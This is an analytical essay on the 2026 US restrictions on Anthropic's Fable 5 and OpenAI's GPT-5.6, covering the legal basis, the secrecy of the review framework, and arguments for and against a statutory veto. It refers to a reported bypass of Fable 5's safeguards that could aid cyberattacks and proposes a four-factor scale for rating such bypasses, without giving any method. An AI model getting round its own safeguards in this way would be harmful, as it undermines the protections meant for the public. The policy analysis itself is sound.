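Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." Anthropic is an interested party, and it neither names the researchers nor quotes a report. CAISI could hardly confirm or correct the claim in public, because the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments that month. If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

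### What the government has said

Officials have only partly explained the order. Bloomberg, which saw the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). He named the kind of misuse he feared but presented no evidence that Fable 5 made it more likely.

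David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended the controls in more detail. According to Lawfare, he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

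People close to Anthropic dispute this. They told Politico that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without details of the threat, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that relayed the story. Both accounts could be true if the deadline came after several hours of calls. How much Anthropic knew when it refused matters more. By Anthropic's own account, the government had given it only verbal evidence, but by that evening the company had also seen a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was behind the order. It therefore knew enough to assess the danger, and it concluded that a recall was unjustified.

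The most detailed official account came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. When a House committee questioned him, he declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI.

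Kessler also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision. Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but they don't have to approve such a letter.

Transformer describes a much smaller role for CAISI than Kessler's answer implies. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and its acting head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models were offline. Kessler and Transformer may both be right, if CAISI measured the model's abilities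 and other people made the decision without paying much attention to the results.

When the controls ended, Lutnick attributed the decision to his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests something had changed since 12 June, presumably the new classifier and Anthropic's promises. But Sexton notes that the administration never explained what had made the model safe enough.

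The legal basis was doubtful too. Commerce had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Customers usually use a frontier model over the internet without receiving a copy, and experts told Freifeld and Shepardson that export rules don't cover such remote access. Harvard Law Review adds that Trump's officials rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights in 2025. Anthropic complied the same evening and had little reason to challenge the controls in court once they were gone.

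### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody can read

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it released the model that day to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news." The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

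The delay of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days and did much less damage than the withdrawal of Fable 5, because nobody lost a product they were already using. But outsiders know even less about the reasons for the delay. With Fable 5, they could at least debate a specific weakness. They don't know what worried officials about GPT-5.6 or what reassured them.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse. The Center for American Progress thinks the company had drawn conclusions from what had just happened to Anthropic, and in July Kessler made the threat fairly plain. When a congressman asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in Trump's order. After that, a developer could still decline, but it had to expect the government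 to use those tools.

The government finished the detailed framework for these reviews by the order's deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The government had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments.

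Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions in a classified test could train its model to do badly on them. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish what level of ability leads to a restriction, how long a review may last and how a developer can object. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American approach with the EU's, where anyone can read the regulator's powers in the statute. It also warns that without a shared standard each company has to negotiate alone, and that a company already in trouble with the government would struggle to refuse its demands.

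Unpublished rules also favour the developers who get to see them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that bigger companies received. Groups from both left and right want the framework published.

### Keeping models from British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies." Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI.

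If a model can find flaws in American systems, testing those systems first is sensible, but it doesn't require keeping the model from an ally's testers. Withholding the model could do considerable harm, because AISI had a better public record than CAISI of finding flaws in these models. If AISI got access only shortly before a release or afterward, developers would lose much of its help.

By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Within about four months the government had moved from a purely voluntary scheme to an export ban, a private request and a reporting duty, and had given and withdrawn an instruction about foreign testers.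 A developer planning a release for the next quarter could hardly predict which rules would apply.

### Competing readings

Transformer and Sexton argue that the main failure in June was that officials didn't use the expertise they had. Sexton writes that the people who acted on the report about Fable 5 had not taken part in the earlier safety tests, and that nobody had systematically established that the model was riskier than others. If this is right, the withdrawal was a false refusal. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and CAISI's reported praise both support that conclusion. Fable 5's quick return is weaker support because the model came back with a new classifier, so the government can say that it approved a safer product than the one it stopped.

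Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, objects to the way the government exercised its power. He opposes formal licensing of AI, but calls the informal scheme "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" because, in his view, an agency established by Congress would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. He also expects the government to retaliate against companies that don't submit to its supposedly voluntary tests. Anthropic's experience is in one way more troubling, because the company did submit Fable 5 for testing, reportedly got approval, and still lost the model three days after release. Developers have less reason to cooperate with government testers if other officials can disregard the results so easily.

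The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that nothing would stop a president from abusing the power. Because officials choose in secret which trusted partners get early access, they could give a new model to one party's national committee before an election and not to the other's. They could also block one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president had invested. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them.

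The intervention can also be seen as a success. It lasted less than three weeks, and afterwards Anthropic had a classifier aimed at the reported weakness. The company had also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and a large amount of computing power for testing, and tell them quickly about serious misuse. Isaac Harris, who heads a non-profit that works on AI and national security, told Thomas and colleagues that there now seemed to be a process for setting standards for American models.

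Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and says its commitments partly reflect that work. It would also have had good reason to fix the weakness without an order. If Sacks is right that the company refused to fix it, the government can claim credit for the new classifier. If the company had only 90 minutes and few details, it had no fair chance to fix the weakness first. The benefit of the intervention therefore depends partly on what the two sides said in a few hours of phone calls, and neither has published a record of them.

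### Whether politics decided the outcome

The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, so many people suspected retaliation. The government placed no controls on GPT-5.5, which could do the same things, and this supports their suspicion. Transformer also attributes the removal of CAISI's director in April partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer.

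But the government restricted OpenAI's next model only two weeks later, which is hard to explain by hostility towards Anthropic alone. It treated OpenAI more mildly, but OpenAI had agreed to what officials asked and Anthropic reportedly had not. The difference could reflect hostility towards Anthropic or a general practice of being harder on companies that refuse. Two cases are too few to tell which, but neither motive has much to do with how dangerous a model is.

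In the earlier example, a veto did more harm than good once officials blocked one model in ten for political reasons. Two interventions can't show whether the real rate is above or below one in ten. More interventions wouldn't help much while officials keep their reasons secret, because outsiders couldn't tell political refusals from honest ones.

### What this says about a regulator created by statute

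CAISI's staff were the officials who probably understood this model best, but they had little influence on these decisions. The decisions are therefore weak evidence about how well an expert regulator would judge, and they give little support to the view that officials can't understand frontier models. Still, supporters of a veto can't simply blame the lack of a statute, because the FRONTIER Act would give the power to suspend a model in an emergency to the Secretary of Commerce, who also signed the June letter. A statute would improve his decision only if it required him to obtain expert findings and held him accountable for ignoring them.

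The June order also weakens the common objection that government is too slow to oversee AI, because officials stopped Fable 5 three days after its release. They acted that quickly partly by skipping a review by other departments, which might have caught the problem with GPT-5.5. Skipping the review to save time was defensible in the first few days, when nobody outside Amazon and Anthropic could have known much about the bypass. It was harder to excuse by the second week, when Anthropic's staff had met officials almost every day and Fable 5 was still unavailable.

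The export law was also a poor tool. It let Lutnick restrict foreigners' access, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so American hospitals and banks lost access too. A regulator with powers designed for AI could have limited Fable 5 to vetted customers while testers examined the bypass. The government took that approach with both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so it was feasible.

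Nor would a review before release have been enough. Fable 5 had gone through one, and the weakness still reached the White House only afterwards, through another company. A regulator that can act after release needs a way to tell serious weaknesses from trivial ones. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a bypass on four things:

1. How much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools.
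2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score very low on the first. The companies writing the scale have an interest in making most weaknesses look minor, so a regulator would have to check the scores itself. Even an imperfect scale would have given officials something more useful to debate in June than whether they had "proof."

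Anthropic responded to the order by supporting a government veto in principle. In its statement that evening, it said that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." A company gives up little by saying this while no such process exists, and a statute would protect Anthropic from orders like Lutnick's. But Anthropic repeated the call for binding rules on 30 June, when it had its models back and could have dropped the subject.

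Such a process could let officials suspend a model for a few days on thin evidence, but require a published finding from CAISI or another testing body before they could extend the suspension. The Supreme Court required something similar of film censors, who had to keep a ban brief and prove their case promptly. In June, this rule would have required the government to say within days whether Amazon's method got anything out of Fable 5 that people couldn't already get from GPT-5.5.
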